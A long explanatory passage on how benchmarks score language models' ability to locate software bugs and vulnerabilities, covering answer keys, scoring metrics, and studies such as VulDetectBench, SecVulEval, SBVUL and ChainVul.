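Planted faults may not resemble real ones, however. Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, in *How Developers Diagnose and Repair Software Bugs*, criticise the practice of changing a single statement and then calling a tool effective if it finds that statement. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) cites one study in which more than 70% of real faults involved more than two locations, and another that put the share above 50%. Localisation studies on real faults report markedly weaker performance than studies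 on planted ones, according to *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (2026). Programs with planted faults can also be so easy that they don't reveal differences between models. Sun and colleagues say that current models often get top scores on them.

Planting a flaw does not settle which statement to blame, either. Someone could create the flaw in `save_name` by deleting the length check from a correct version. If line 3 or line 4 were then marked as faulty, the other line would be as reasonable an answer as before.

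### Keys from experts

Expert annotation avoids both problems, since people can read real code and ignore irrelevant edits. It is also the most accurate method in the audits Ouchebara and Dupont cite. In SVEN, the dataset Steenhoek and colleagues used, 94% of the function labels were correct, but it contains only 1,606 functions in nine weakness categories.

Expert labelling is slow. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that for PatchDB, a collection of security patches, people confirmed only 25% of the candidates they checked, although these had already looked promising. Herbold and colleagues needed so much labour that 45 of their recruits became co-authors. The labellers still actively disagreed about roughly 11% of the lines. For 14.3% of lines in production code, fewer than three of the four labellers agreed, mostly because they could not settle whether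 a change belonged to the fix.

A language model can reduce the labelling work by writing the first draft. Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) did this in *SBVUL* for 200 real C and C++ functions with a median length of 96 lines. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the CVE description, the developers' message and the patch, and asked it to mark the statements that perform the operation an attacker would exploit. Two authors then checked every function individually and discussed their differences until they agreed. They changed the draft for six functions, mostly by marking the statement that performs the unsafe operation instead of a check. They also removed four functions because the flaw was a missing statement whose effect appeared only in other functions, which left nothing to mark.

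The finished expert key marks 380 statements, and the patches modified only 37% of them. In 113 of the 200 functions, the patch changed none of the marked statements, so a model could match the key perfectly and still score zero against the lines that the patch modified.

The experts are not necessarily right where they differ from the patch. Pinzger and colleagues designed their key to list trigger points, so a model that named a missing check could lose marks even if it understood the flaw. They reduced this problem by telling the models which kind of statement to report. Their reviewers also saw the draft before judging the code, which may have made them more likely to accept it. The researchers acknowledge that the key may favour statements that Opus 5.5 identifies as exploitable, and Opus 5.5 was the best of the four models they tested.

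### How far professionals agree

An answer key written by experts is reliable only to the extent that the experts agree. In *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017) had 11 professional software engineers and one researcher independently debug 27 real bugs in `find` and `grep`, two widely used command-line programs of 17,000 and 19,000 lines. For each bug, each participant received a bug report, the code and a failing test, and was asked for three to five code regions needed to explain the bug, a written account of its cause, and a patch. The work took the participants 29 working days in total.

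On average, about 85% of participants gave essentially the same diagnosis of a bug. They also agreed about the most important location, which more than 75% of them named for at least half of the bugs. Agreement fell quickly after that. For the middle half of the bugs, between half and two thirds of participants named the second most common location, and between a third and a half named the third.

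These figures are encouraging for anyone who wants to build a key, but participants could each name up to five regions, which made overlap more likely than if each had to choose one faulty statement. A typical diagnosis also referred to about ten statements, so a key with a single statement would omit most of the code that the participants thought a reader needed.

They agreed less about repairs. For 18 of the 27 bugs, at least one correct fix differed in concept from the developers' own. To fix a null pointer, for example, one person might set up the missing memory and another might add a check. Only 69% of the 290 submitted patches changed any statement named in the agreed diagnosis.

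For one bug in `find`, an answer key based on the agreed diagnosis would differ from one based on the developers' patch. The command `find -mtime -2` should list files less than two days old, but it listed files exactly two days old. The program called a function that read the minus sign and moved a pointer past it, so a second call to the function missed the sign. The diagnosis includes both calls and the line that moves the pointer. The patch changes none of those statements. It adds two lines, which save the pointer before the first call and restore it afterwards.

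### One bug, several successful repairs

*From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) provides larger-scale evidence on how repairs vary, using coding agents instead of people and covering bugs in general, not only vulnerabilities. Its two main benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, with 500 Python tasks that each start from a written description of a problem, and Defects4J, with 854 Java bugs that each come with a failing test. Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) tried to repair every bug without help, and then again with locations suggested by each of three localisation methods, for a total of 16,248 attempts.

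With the suggestions, the agents' success rate at repairing bugs fell in 17 of 18 comparisons. The changes ranged from −4.45 to +0.40 percentage points, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the suggested locations were wrong, so Shi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Luna with correct locations, taken from the benchmark's reference patch, and with a written cause that gave no location. On SWE-bench Verified, it repaired 73.4% of the bugs with neither, 76.2% with the name of the function or other code unit to change, 77.8% with the cause and 80.0% with both. Its success rate was also higher with the cause than with the location in two of the three other settings.

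The study by Islam and colleagues lacked this comparison, although the reader here is an agent. The result suggests that an explanation can be at least as useful as a location, and that the two together can be more useful. The margins are small, though, and the researchers ran each task only once. The locations were files and named units of code, not statements. GPT-5.6 Luna had the correct patch when it wrote the descriptions of causes, so they may be better than those an analyst would normally receive.

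Shi and colleagues then asked whether a single reference patch is a fair key.

| Measure | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| Reference patch only inserts code | 20.0% | 28.8% |
| Reference patch includes at least one insertion with no matching line in the faulty code | 52.4% | 63.6% |
| Successful repairs changed different lines | 39.3% | 44.7% |
| Successful repairs changed different files | 11.6% | 9.9% |

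The first two rows cover all tasks. The last two cover cases in which the same model repaired the same bug at least twice (1,095 on SWE-bench Verified and 1,851 on Defects4J). In roughly two out of five of these cases, the model's successful patches did not all change the same lines.

That figure probably includes some bad patches, because a repair counted as successful if it passed the tests. In the experiment by Böhme and colleagues, 97% of patches passed the provided test but only 63% passed code review. Two patches that make the same main edit but differ in a minor one may also count as different. On the other hand, each case compares at most four attempts by one model, and a group of developers might vary more.

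These are general bugs, but the share of insertion-only fixes is similar for vulnerabilities. It was 32.6% in VulSpot and 29% (58 of 200) among the patches that Pinzger and colleagues examined. None of these studies measured how often successful repairs of vulnerabilities change different lines.

Researchers who know about these problems still use patches as answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of repair agents, scores localisation against the files in the developers' patch, though it acknowledges that an equivalent repair might change other files. It defends this choice on the grounds that the patch is a consistent and reproducible target for every agent. This is a fair defence for ranking agents, provided that the key's omissions do not favour one of them. It is weaker when someone reads the score as the share of bugs an agent can locate.

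### Reading a low location score

A model whose answer doesn't match the key may have misunderstood the program, or it may have named a reasonable statement that the key leaves out. Pinzger and colleagues could partly separate these cases because they also had an LLM judge compare each explanation with the key's rationale, regardless of which line the model reported. In each configuration, 30 to 84 findings gave the right root cause but counted as wrong because they pointed to a line outside the key. That is a lot compared with the 92 to 230 findings that matched the key in the main runs. The researchers conclude that their scores may understate what the models can do.

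Some of those findings may still be real location errors. A model can describe a missing length check correctly but point to an unrelated copy, and a location score should catch this failure. Someone would have to read the reported lines to know how many of the findings were of this kind.

*SemLoc* (2026) describes a localisation method that tests a suspected line by patching the code and rerunning the tests. In 366 cases its first choice was wrong according to the key but passed this check, and 55.5% of those choices were within one line of the keyed line. Only 26.5% of the wrong choices that the check showed to be irrelevant were that close. Many near misses are therefore places where a repair also works, at least as judged by the tests.

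If the answer key for `save_name` contains only the copy, a model that reports the size calculation scores zero, even though its answer is not wrong. A model that wrongly blames `sprintf` in `get_conn_text` gets the same score.

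## Scoring a reported location

Software can't easily compare a sentence such as "the copy lacks a length check" with an answer key that lists faulty lines, so tests require the location in a fixed form: quoted code, a line number, a range of lines, or a ranked list of candidates. An answer in any of these forms can fail to match the file even when the model has found the flaw.

### The form of the answer

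Liu and colleagues ask for quoted code in VulDetectBench. Their prompt reads "Which line of code is the root cause point of the vulnerability?" and tells the model to reply with code only. They split the reply into lines and count how many are also in the answer key. Quoting suits a language model, which can copy a line without counting its position. But a quotation identifies a place only if the text occurs once. C functions often repeat a line such as `free(buf);` in several error branches, and only one of them may release the memory too early. A model may also join a statement that the source spreads over three lines, or quote a line that is not in the program. Some models add prose, as in one sample reply in the paper that opens with a sentence placing the root cause in a function called `my_malloc`.

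A line number distinguishes between repeated statements, but the model has to get the number right. In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization*, Xiao, Gong and colleagues (2025) asked four models to answer in the form "Line X: bug statement". One of their prompts tells the model to number the lines itself, which suggests that the code came without numbers. They remove stray spaces and formatting, discard numbers that do not exist in the file, and compare the rest with the key. A model that quotes the right statement but gives a number one too low therefore gets no credit. They acknowledge that inconsistent numbers and incomplete fragments may cause them to reject some reasonable answers.

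A range of lines allows for small counting errors and can hold a whole multi-line statement, but it can also be so wide that it hardly narrows the search. A ranked list puts the most likely place first, as the debugging tool in Parnin and Orso's experiment did. This suits an analyst willing to check a few places, and it lets a model list both the missing check and the unsafe copy when it is unclear which one the answer key contains.

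No fixed form fully solves the problem of fixes that only add code.

### Lines and expressions

Researchers often describe these tests as statement-level but usually score them by line. If a faulty call spans three lines and the model reports only the first, it has found the statement but matched only one of the three lines in the answer key.

Separating an expression from the rest of its line requires column positions. SARIF (Static Analysis Results Interchange Format), a public standard for the reports that code-analysis tools produce, already supports them. It describes a region of a file by its starting line and can add an end line and the starting and ending columns. A SARIF report could mark `count * sizeof(char *)` in the six-line example from the first section without marking the `malloc` call around it.

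Public tests of language models do not appear to score columns. Liu and colleagues mention label files in SARIF format among their source data, but their location scores count whole lines. Another task in their benchmark comes closest to an expression-level test, asking for the names of the data objects and functions involved in a flaw. A variable name is smaller than a statement, but it doesn't identify a position, since the same variable may appear on many lines.

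### One answer, several scores

Suppose a function has 300 lines and the key contains lines 210 and 211. A model reports lines 140, 210 and 215, in that order.

One of the three reported lines is right, so precision is 1/3. The model found one of the two keyed lines, so recall is 1/2, and F1 is 2/5. *Intersection over union* divides the number of lines in both the answer and the key by the number in either. Only line 210 is in both, and four lines (140, 210, 211 and 215) are in at least one, so the score is 1/4. *Any-overlap* gives full credit if the answer includes any keyed line, so it is 1. *Top-N* gives credit if one of the first N candidates is right. Top-1 is 0 because the model put line 140 first, and top-3 is 1. *Exact match* requires the two sets of lines to be identical, so it is 0.

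The table compares this answer with two others. One gives the whole function as a single range, and the other gives only line 209, just above the key.

| Measure | Lines 140, 210, 215 | Lines 1–300 as one range | Line 209 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1/3 | 1/150 | 0 |
| Recall | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| F1 | 2/5 | 2/151 | 0 |
| Intersection over union | 1/4 | 1/150 | 0 |
| Any-overlap | 1 | 1 | 0 |
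| Top-1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The whole-function answer does not help an analyst, yet it gets perfect scores on recall, any-overlap and top-1. It scores poorly on precision, F1 and intersection over union, which fall as the answer grows. Such answers can also score well on top-N if the test allows wide ranges. If the same model had listed all 300 lines individually, starting from line 1, its top-1 and top-3 scores would both be 0.

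Conversely, the answer that names line 209 scores zero on every measure in the table, although a person who opened the file there would see the flaw immediately.

F1 and intersection over union contain the same information about a single answer. If F is the F1 score, intersection over union is F / (2 − F), which gives 0.4 / 1.6 = 1/4 in the example. The two scores always rank two answers to the same question in the same order. But when averaged over many programs, they can rank two models differently, because intersection over union gives less credit to partly correct answers.

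Some tests accept near misses. VulnGym, a 2026 benchmark of flaws in real projects, requires the right file and accepts any line within five lines of the one in the answer key. Lines 209 and 215 would both count as matches. But the rule would also accept any line of the five-line `save_name` function from the previous section, so the score cannot show whether a model chose the size calculation or the copy.

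A VulnGym score also depends on what counts as one success. The benchmark contains 184 reviewed advisories (public notices of vulnerabilities) and 408 annotated entries, according to *Repository-Level Coding Agent Vulnerability Detection Gaps*, a page from Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems. An advisory counts as found if at least one of its entries matches. On the hardest part of the benchmark, the best agent found 22.58% of the advisories but 15.22% of the entries.

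### VulDetectBench

VulDetectBench, published by Liu and colleagues in June 2024, has five tasks intended to get progressively harder, from deciding whether code is vulnerable to locating the exact line. They tested 17 models, three of them commercial (GPT-4, Gemini-Pro and Baidu's ERNIE 4.0). All have since been superseded, so the results describe the state of the field in 2024.

| Task | What the model has to give | Programs | Best score |
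|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the code is vulnerable | 1,000 | 85.0% accuracy (ERNIE 4.0) |
| 2 | The CWE category, from five options | 500 | 93.0% on the strict scale (GPT-4) |
| 3 | The key data objects and function calls | 100 | 30.3% recall (Mixtral 8x22B) |
| 4 | The root-cause line or lines | 100 | 24.3% URS (GPT-4), 28.0% ORS (ERNIE 4.0) |
| 5 | The trigger-point line or lines | 100 | 22.4% URS (ERNIE 4.0), 18.9% ORS (Gemini-Pro) |

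Tasks 3 to 5 use the same 100 programs, which come from real C projects such as OpenSSL and FFmpeg, with planted flaws, and cover 38 weakness categories. Each is about 1,000 to 3,400 tokens (words or fragments of words) long, or perhaps 100 to 340 lines at roughly ten tokens a line. Liu and colleagues kept every program under 4,000 tokens, partly because longer ones might contain more than one flaw.

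In Task 2, the options are the correct category, a broader category that contains it, two unrelated ones and "No Vulnerability". The strict scale gives half a point for the broader category, and the moderate scale gives a full point. In Task 3, a model might have to name the buffer involved in an overflow and the functions that read or write it. The main score for Task 3 is macro recall, which is recall averaged over the programs.

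According to the paper's summary, models achieved over 80% on detection and classification and under 30% on the detailed tasks. The first figure describes the best models, as only two of the 17 exceeded 80% accuracy in Task 1 and the median was 69.4%. The 30% bound is slightly too low for Task 3, where Mixtral 8x22B reached 30.26%.

The drop from 80% to 30% also exaggerates how much harder locating is, because guessing on a yes-or-no question yields about 50% if the two answers are equally common, whereas picking one line at random from 300 would almost never succeed. The prompts for Tasks 4 and 5 also ask for one "line of code", although the paper notes that a root cause can involve many lines. If a key has five lines and a model correctly names one, as instructed, both recall and intersection over union are only 20%.

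### Formulas that do not fit the results

Liu and colleagues use two measures for Tasks 4 and 5, URS and ORS. For each program, they count the lines that the model's output and the answer key have in common. The printed formula for URS divides this count by the number of lines in the output, and the one for ORS divides it by the number of lines in the union of the output and the key. They average the results over all programs. By these formulas, URS is precision, although the paper's text calls it recall, and ORS is intersection over union.

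The union contains every line of the output, so it is at least as large. ORS therefore cannot exceed URS for any program, and the same must hold for the averages. In the worked example, URS would be 1/3 and ORS 1/4. But in the main results for Task 4, ORS is higher than URS for both GPT-4 (27.07 versus 24.26) and Gemini-Pro (23.51 versus 14.64).

Reading URS as recall doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because recall divides by the number of lines in the key, which can't be larger than the number in the union. Swapping the two columns doesn't help either, because ERNIE 4.0's results on Task 5 (22.43 and 10.38) fit the printed order. Thirteen models scored above zero on the two locating tasks, and ORS is higher than URS in 22 of their 26 pairs of figures.

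The README in a public copy of Liu and colleagues' code repository contains the five prompts but no formulas or scoring code. The material there does not show how the researchers calculated the scores, so it is unclear which measure either column reports.

The paper has other inconsistencies. The formula for micro recall, the second score in Task 3, divides by the number of items the model reported, which makes it a formula for precision. GPT-4's macro recall on Task 3 is 20.21% in one table and 32.5% in another, although both appear to cover the same 100 programs. In Task 2, four models scored higher on the strict scale than on the moderate one, which should be more generous.

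The broad result probably holds despite these problems, since no model reached 30% on either measure in Tasks 4 and 5. Finer comparisons between models do not hold up. Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was the best model for locating flaws, but it led on only one of the four location scores.

### What the same programs showed

The paper's more informative comparison covers five models on all five tasks, using the same 100 programs. GPT-4 scored 100 on the verdict, 76.5 on the category, 27.1 on the root cause and 17.9 on the trigger point. Llama 3 8B also scored 100 on the verdict, but about 1 on each locating task. Because all 100 programs contain a flaw, a model that always answered "yes" would score 100 on the verdict, so that score alone is weak evidence of understanding.

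Liu and colleagues then recalculated the scores, counting a program only if the model had passed the earlier verdict and category tasks. GPT-4's root-cause score fell from 27.1 to 22.6. Gemini-Pro's fell from 23.4 to 6.0, so it had earned most of its credit on programs where it had missed the flaw or chosen the wrong category. This can happen because the root-cause question presupposes a flaw, so a model that would have called the program safe still has to name a line, and the most suspicious-looking line is sometimes right.

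Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before answering raised its macro recall on Task 3 from 20.21% to 45.54%, but on Task 4 it lowered URS from 24.26 to 1.25 and ORS from 27.07 to 16.77. Step-by-step answers contain many lines that are not code, and counting those lines would lower a score that divides by the length of the reply. The reasoning may therefore have improved the model's understanding while making its answers harder to score, although these figures are not enough to confirm that.

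Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, had a much larger effect. It raised Llama 3 8B's score from 1.10 to 39.00 on the root cause and from 0.53 to 52.07 on the trigger point. These gains may overstate what the model learned about vulnerabilities. The paper's account of the experiment does not identify the training programs, and the source data contain hundreds of variants of each project. If the training and test programs came from the same projects, they would share much of their code.

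### Ranges that only have to overlap

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) uses a looser rule for ordinary bugs. The agent was given a failing test from Defects4J, the collection of Java bugs described in the previous section. It could read the project's files but could not run the code or see the error message, and it had to return a ranked list of line ranges.

The researchers built the answer key from the developers' patch, treating each block of changes as one region. For deleted lines, the region runs from the first deleted line to the last. For an insertion, it is the position where the new code goes, so that patches that only add code can also be matched. A reported range matches a region if the two overlap, even by a single line.

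An answer succeeds at top-N under *All* if its first N ranges together touch every region of the patch, and under *Any* if they touch at least one. In the worked example, lines 210 and 211 form one region, so the answer succeeds under both rules at top-3, even though the model never reported line 211.

Ugare and Chandra compared an ordinary prompt with a structured one. The structured prompt makes the agent state what the test expects, trace the code the test runs, and state where that code departs from the expectation. Every location the agent reports must be based on one of those statements. The table gives the results on the 90 bugs in their larger sample that they could evaluate.

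| Model and prompt | All, top-1 | All, top-5 | Any, top-1 | Any, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary | 30.0% | 43.3% | 53.3% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, structured | 34.4% | 47.8% | 58.9% | 68.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary | 20.0% | 31.1% | 35.6% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, structured | 16.7% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

The choice of rule matters more here than the choice of prompt. With the structured prompt, the same Opus 4.5 answers score 47.8% under All and 68.9% under Any. The structured prompt added 4.5 percentage points under All at top-5, or four bugs out of 90. Sonnet 4.5 did worse with the structured prompt on every measure in this sample, although Ugare and Chandra describe the improvement as consistent. In a smaller sample of 43 bugs, where the relevant code all fit in one prompt, the gain for Opus 4.5 was larger, from 60.5% to 72.1%.

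The All score also depends partly on the patch. Five of the 90 bugs had more than five separate regions, so an agent with five narrow guesses could not succeed on them. The Any score gives full credit to an agent that finds only one of six places that need changing.

One of their cases shows the overlap rule working well. In Mockito, a Java testing library, a function calls itself endlessly and the program crashes. With the ordinary prompt, the agent reported lines 181–189, where the crash happens. It correctly explained the endless recursion but did not trace where the bad data came from. With the structured prompt, its first choice was lines 73–81. That range includes line 80, where the program overwrites a safe value with one that refers to itself, and line 79, where the developers made their fix. The overlap rule rightly gives this answer full credit, whereas intersection over union would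 be 1/9 if the key were line 79 alone.

The rule as described does not penalise wide ranges, so a range covering the whole file would also match. The five ranges in the Mockito answer total only 37 lines, so the agent wasn't exploiting this. But without the average width of the ranges, a reader cannot tell how much code an analyst would have to read after a typical "success".

Some of the correct answers may also have come from memory. With the ordinary prompt, the agent sometimes named the right place immediately. On one bug in the Closure project, it did so after reading only the test. Defects4J has been public since 2014, so a model may well have seen the bug and its fix during training.

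### Sets of lines that must match exactly

Xiao and colleagues use a much stricter rule alongside a partial one. They gave each model the faulty Java file and asked for the buggy lines. Under *exact match*, the reported line numbers must be identical to those in the answer key. Under *partial match*, they calculate precision, recall and F1 for each file and average the results.

The four models were GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The programs came from HumanEval-Java, a set of 163 short programs with planted bugs, and an older version of Defects4J with 395 real bugs. On Defects4J, the models were tested with and without the bug report. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the four on most measures.

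| Measure | HumanEval-Java | Defects4J, code only | Defects4J, with bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, one attempt | 52.9% | 4.6% | 17.9% |
| Exact match at least once in ten attempts | 68.7% | 5.8% | 23.9% |
| Precision | 72.1% | 13.4% | 40.9% |
| Recall | 71.4% | 14.7% | 32.6% |
| F1 | 69.7% | 11.3% | 31.9% |

The models do much worse at locating real bugs than planted ones, and giving them the bug report recovers only part of the loss. They already had the right file, so the difficulty was finding the faulty lines within it.

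Some scores are low because the key contains several lines. With the bug report, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the key at least once in ten attempts for 46% of files with one buggy line, 11% of files with two and none with four or more. About a quarter of the Defects4J files have four or more buggy lines. A model that found five of six buggy lines would fail just like one that found none, so exact match tests whether a model can reproduce the patch's outline more than whether it can find the bug.

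The second row of the table also needs careful reading. Xiao and colleagues asked each model each question 13 times. Their Pass@k score estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts is exactly right. If c of the n attempts were right, the score is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that was right in three of 13 attempts has a Pass@1 of 23%, a Pass@5 of 80% and a Pass@10 of nearly 100%. An analyst without the answer key wouldn't know which attempt to believe, so Pass@1 better reflects how useful a single report is.

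The paper's "Top@5" is also a score over repeated attempts, and it requires at least one of the first five complete answers to be exactly right. Ugare and Chandra's top-5 covers five ranked locations within one answer, so a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Average scores can hide very different behaviour on individual files. On Defects4J without bug reports, DeepSeek-V3 had a precision of 6.5%, a recall of 20.7% and an F1 of 5.3%. The F1 is lower than both precision and recall because Xiao and colleagues average the F1 of each file instead of calculating it from the average precision and recall. On some files, DeepSeek-V3 probably achieved its recall by listing many lines, which left precision and F1 near zero. It wrote about 1,000 tokens per file, compared with about 60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

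Two older kinds of tool scored far lower on Defects4J than the language models, which had F1 scores of 5.3–11.3%. PMD, which checks Java code against fixed rules, scored 1.4%, and LineDef, a trained model that ranks lines by risk, scored 2.3%. They scored lower even though the researchers gave them an advantage by taking as many lines from each tool's ranking as there were in the answer key, so their answers were always the right length.

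Asking the models to reason step by step helped some and hurt others, much as it did in VulDetectBench. DeepSeek-V3's F1 on Defects4J with bug reports rose from 18.0% to 24.0%, while GPT-4.1 mini's F1 on HumanEval-Java fell from 70.3% to 31.9%. The step-by-step prompt told the models to number the lines themselves, so counting errors may explain part of the fall, though the researchers did not test this.

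The models were also inconsistent. Xiao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. Given only the code, each model still gave at least two different sets of lines over the 13 attempts for 71–87% of the Defects4J cases. Consistency did not guarantee accuracy. On HumanEval-Java, GPT-4.1 mini gave the same answer every time for at least half of the programs, but a single answer was exactly right only 46% of the time.

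This study and *Agentic Code Reasoning* both use bugs from Defects4J, but the 23.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 47.8% for Opus 4.5 don't measure how much better the later model is at locating faults. The tasks and scoring rules were different. Opus 4.5 had to find the right file, but it could explore the project and only had to touch each region of the patch. Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the right file and nothing else from the project, and it had to name every line.

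## Requiring the right statement and the right reason together

Location scores don't measure whether a model's reason is right, and scores for written explanations don't always measure whether the model found the faulty line. Since 2025, several research groups have asked models for both the line and the reason.

### SecVulEval

In May 2025, Ahmed and colleagues released SecVulEval, the dataset of labelled statements mentioned earlier. It contains 25,440 C and C++ functions, with a median length of 44 lines, and covers 5,867 CVEs.

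Five language models were tested, each in the same pipeline of agents. One agent summarises a function and lists what might be wrong with it, another looks up definitions from elsewhere in the project, and a third decides whether the function is vulnerable. If it answers yes, it must list the faulty statements with the line number, text and a reason for each. A final agent reviews the list and can send it back for another attempt.

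Ahmed and colleagues marked the answers for 300 functions by hand, 120 of them vulnerable, because software could not judge the prose or recognise when a model had reasonably named a statement other than the labelled one. An answer counted as correct if it named the labelled statements and explained the flaw correctly, with three allowances. If the patch fixed the same flaw in several places, naming one of them was enough. An answer could include up to two unrelated statements. It could also name the trigger point instead of the labelled statement, so a model that blamed the unsafe copy in `save_name` would not lose marks for missing the place where the developers put their check.

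The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached an F1 of only 23.83%, compared with 53.89% when scored on the verdict alone. GPT-4.1 was close behind at 22.38%, and the three open models scored between 7% and 15%.

Ahmed and colleagues' published F1 of 23.83% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is probably too high by their own definition. They wrote that a correct verdict with wrong reasoning should count as a miss at the statement level. The model called 215 of the 300 functions vulnerable. The published percentages imply that 90 of these really were vulnerable, out of 119 (one fewer than the sample should contain), and that 33 of the 90 answers also had the right statement and reason. Counting the other 57 as misses gives a recall of 28% (33 out of 119) and an F1 of about 20%. The published recall of 53.23% (33 out of 62) omits those 57 functions. Omitting such functions also reproduces the published recall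 of the other four models.

On either calculation, fewer than four in ten of its correct verdicts came with both the right statement and the right reason. Ahmed and colleagues did not report how many of the other answers had a wrong statement, a wrong reason or both, so the result does not show which requirement the models failed more often.

The false alarms show how a model can give a plausible reason for flagging a correct line. GPT-4.1 flagged line 10 of one function because the pointer `pep->ring` might be null, although the function checks it on line 6. In another function, it reported a possible use-after-free because the code frees `tmp_path`, although the function returns immediately afterwards without using it again.

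Nobody appears to have published statement-level scores for newer models on SecVulEval. *Seclens*, a benchmark paper from April 2026, still lists 23.83% as the best result. Pinzger and colleagues cite the same figure in November 2026, but they give the sample as 1,000 functions, while the first version of the SecVulEval paper gives 300.

### Newer models on a different test

The closest thing to an update is the test that Pinzger and colleagues built on their expert answer key of 380 statements. Their tool, SBVUL, uses two agents. The first reads a function and its project and proposes suspicious statements, each with a line number and an explanation. The second confirms each proposal, rules it out or marks it uncertain.

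A confirmed finding counts as correct only if its line is in the key and an LLM judge, Sonnet 5.5, accepts its explanation. The researchers also ran the tool on the patched versions of all 200 functions, where every confirmed finding counts as a false alarm. The table shows how often each model succeeded.

| Model and reasoning effort | Vulnerable functions where the first agent named a keyed line | Vulnerable functions with a confirmed finding at the right line for the right reason | Patched functions with a confirmed finding | Statement F1, all functions |
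|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 (27B), medium | 56% | 26% | 23% | 0.264 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 73% | 57% | 61% | 0.292 |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 69% | 43% | 37% | 0.300 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 77% | 66% | 52% | 0.400 |
| Opus 5.5, extra high | 77% | 73% | 54% | 0.414 |

The first agent ran at medium effort in both Opus 5.5 rows and without extended reasoning for Qwen 3.8. The best F1 is 0.414, with a precision of 0.315 and a recall of 0.605. It is not directly comparable with the SecVulEval figure, because the functions, the key and the counting method differ.

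When a confirmed finding was on a keyed line, the judge accepted its explanation in 94–99% of cases, depending on the model. Checking the reason as well as the line therefore changed little in this test. Most of the drop between the second and third columns must have come from the second agent, which failed to confirm many correct proposals.

A right line was strong evidence of a right reason, but the reverse was less reliable, since each configuration produced 30 to 84 findings that gave the right cause but cited a line outside the key. The difference is probably because many lines can illustrate a correctly described cause, while a model that picks the one unsafe operation out of a long function has usually understood why it is unsafe.

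The 94–99% may be somewhat too high. The judge saw the line numbers in both the key and the finding. It was told to ignore whether they matched, but a match may still have made it more lenient. It also did not see the source code, so it could not catch a misread line. A second judge, DeepSeek V4.1, agreed with it on 96–98% of the findings by the two Anthropic models, which reduces the worry that the first judge, Sonnet 5.5, favoured its own family.

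The more serious weakness was that Opus 5.5 confirmed a finding in more than half of the functions whose flaw the developers had already fixed. Some of those findings may describe other real flaws, which the rule does not allow for. But Opus 5.5's precision of 31.5% also depends on having equal numbers of vulnerable and patched functions. Pinzger and colleagues calculate that it would fall to about 2.4% if only 3% of functions were vulnerable.

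They also scored the same answers under a looser rule from an earlier benchmark. It accepts a correct explanation at any line, and it counts a finding in a patched function as a false alarm only if the finding describes the flaw that the patch fixed. Opus 5.5 at its highest effort handled both versions of a function correctly in 73 of the 200 pairs under the strict rule and in 151 under the looser one. Relaxing the line requirement alone could have added at most 11 pairs, because the model classified 84 correctly without any check on lines or reasons. Nearly all of the remaining gain came from no longer counting unrelated findings in patched code as false alarms.

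Results also varied with the kind of flaw. At its highest effort, Opus 5.5 gave the right line and reason for 84% of the out-of-bounds accesses, where a specific operation reads or writes the wrong memory. No configuration did so for more than one of the five resource-management flaws, such as memory that the program never releases. The researchers suggest that a missing release or check may leave no single statement to identify.

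### A chain of statements and conditions

Sun and colleagues respond to that problem with the chains of statements and conditions mentioned earlier, which they call *root cause chains*. Their benchmark, ChainVul, includes one for each of its real C and C++ flaws.

They illustrate it with a function that fetches the headers of newsgroup messages. The version below is shortened further, with new line labels.

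```
memory.c
M1  void *mutt_mem_calloc(size_t nmemb, size_t size) {
M2      if (!nmemb || !size)
M3          return NULL;
M4      ...                     /* otherwise reserve the memory */
M5  }

nntp.c, inside nntp_fetch_headers
N1  struct NntpData *nntp_data = ctx->data;
N2  fc.messages = mutt_mem_calloc(length, 1);
N3  if (rc == 0) {
N4      if (!fc.messages[idx])
N5          ...
N6  }
N7  snprintf(..., fc.messages[idx], nntp_data->group);
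```

`mutt_mem_calloc` reserves memory, but it returns a null pointer if the caller asks for zero items. Line N2 stores the result, so if `length` is zero, the program then tries to read through a null pointer, at N4 if `rc` is zero and at N7 otherwise. The developers fixed this by adding a check after N2 that makes the function return early.

Formally, a chain is a pair (Λ, Φ). Λ is a set of statements, which the researchers divide into *key statements*, needed to trigger the flaw, and *supporting statements*, which only show how the program gets from one key statement to another. Φ is a set of *triggering conditions* describing where the bad value comes from (the source), how it travels (the propagation) and where it does harm (the sink).

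| Part of the chain | In the example |
|---|---|
| Key statements | M3, N4, N7 |
| Supporting statements | M2, N2, N3 |
| Source condition | M3 returns a null pointer |
| Propagation condition | N2 stores that pointer in `fc.messages` |
| Sink condition | N4 or N7 reads through `fc.messages` |

The test `rc == 0` is not a triggering condition, because the program can also crash at N7 without passing through it. The chain includes M3, which is in a different file from the fix. A key made from the patch in the usual way would be empty.

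The same function has a second flaw. Line N1 copies the pointer `ctx->data`, and N7 reads through the copy without checking it. If `ctx->data` is null, the program crashes at N7 for a reason unrelated to `length`, and the developers' patch does not prevent it.

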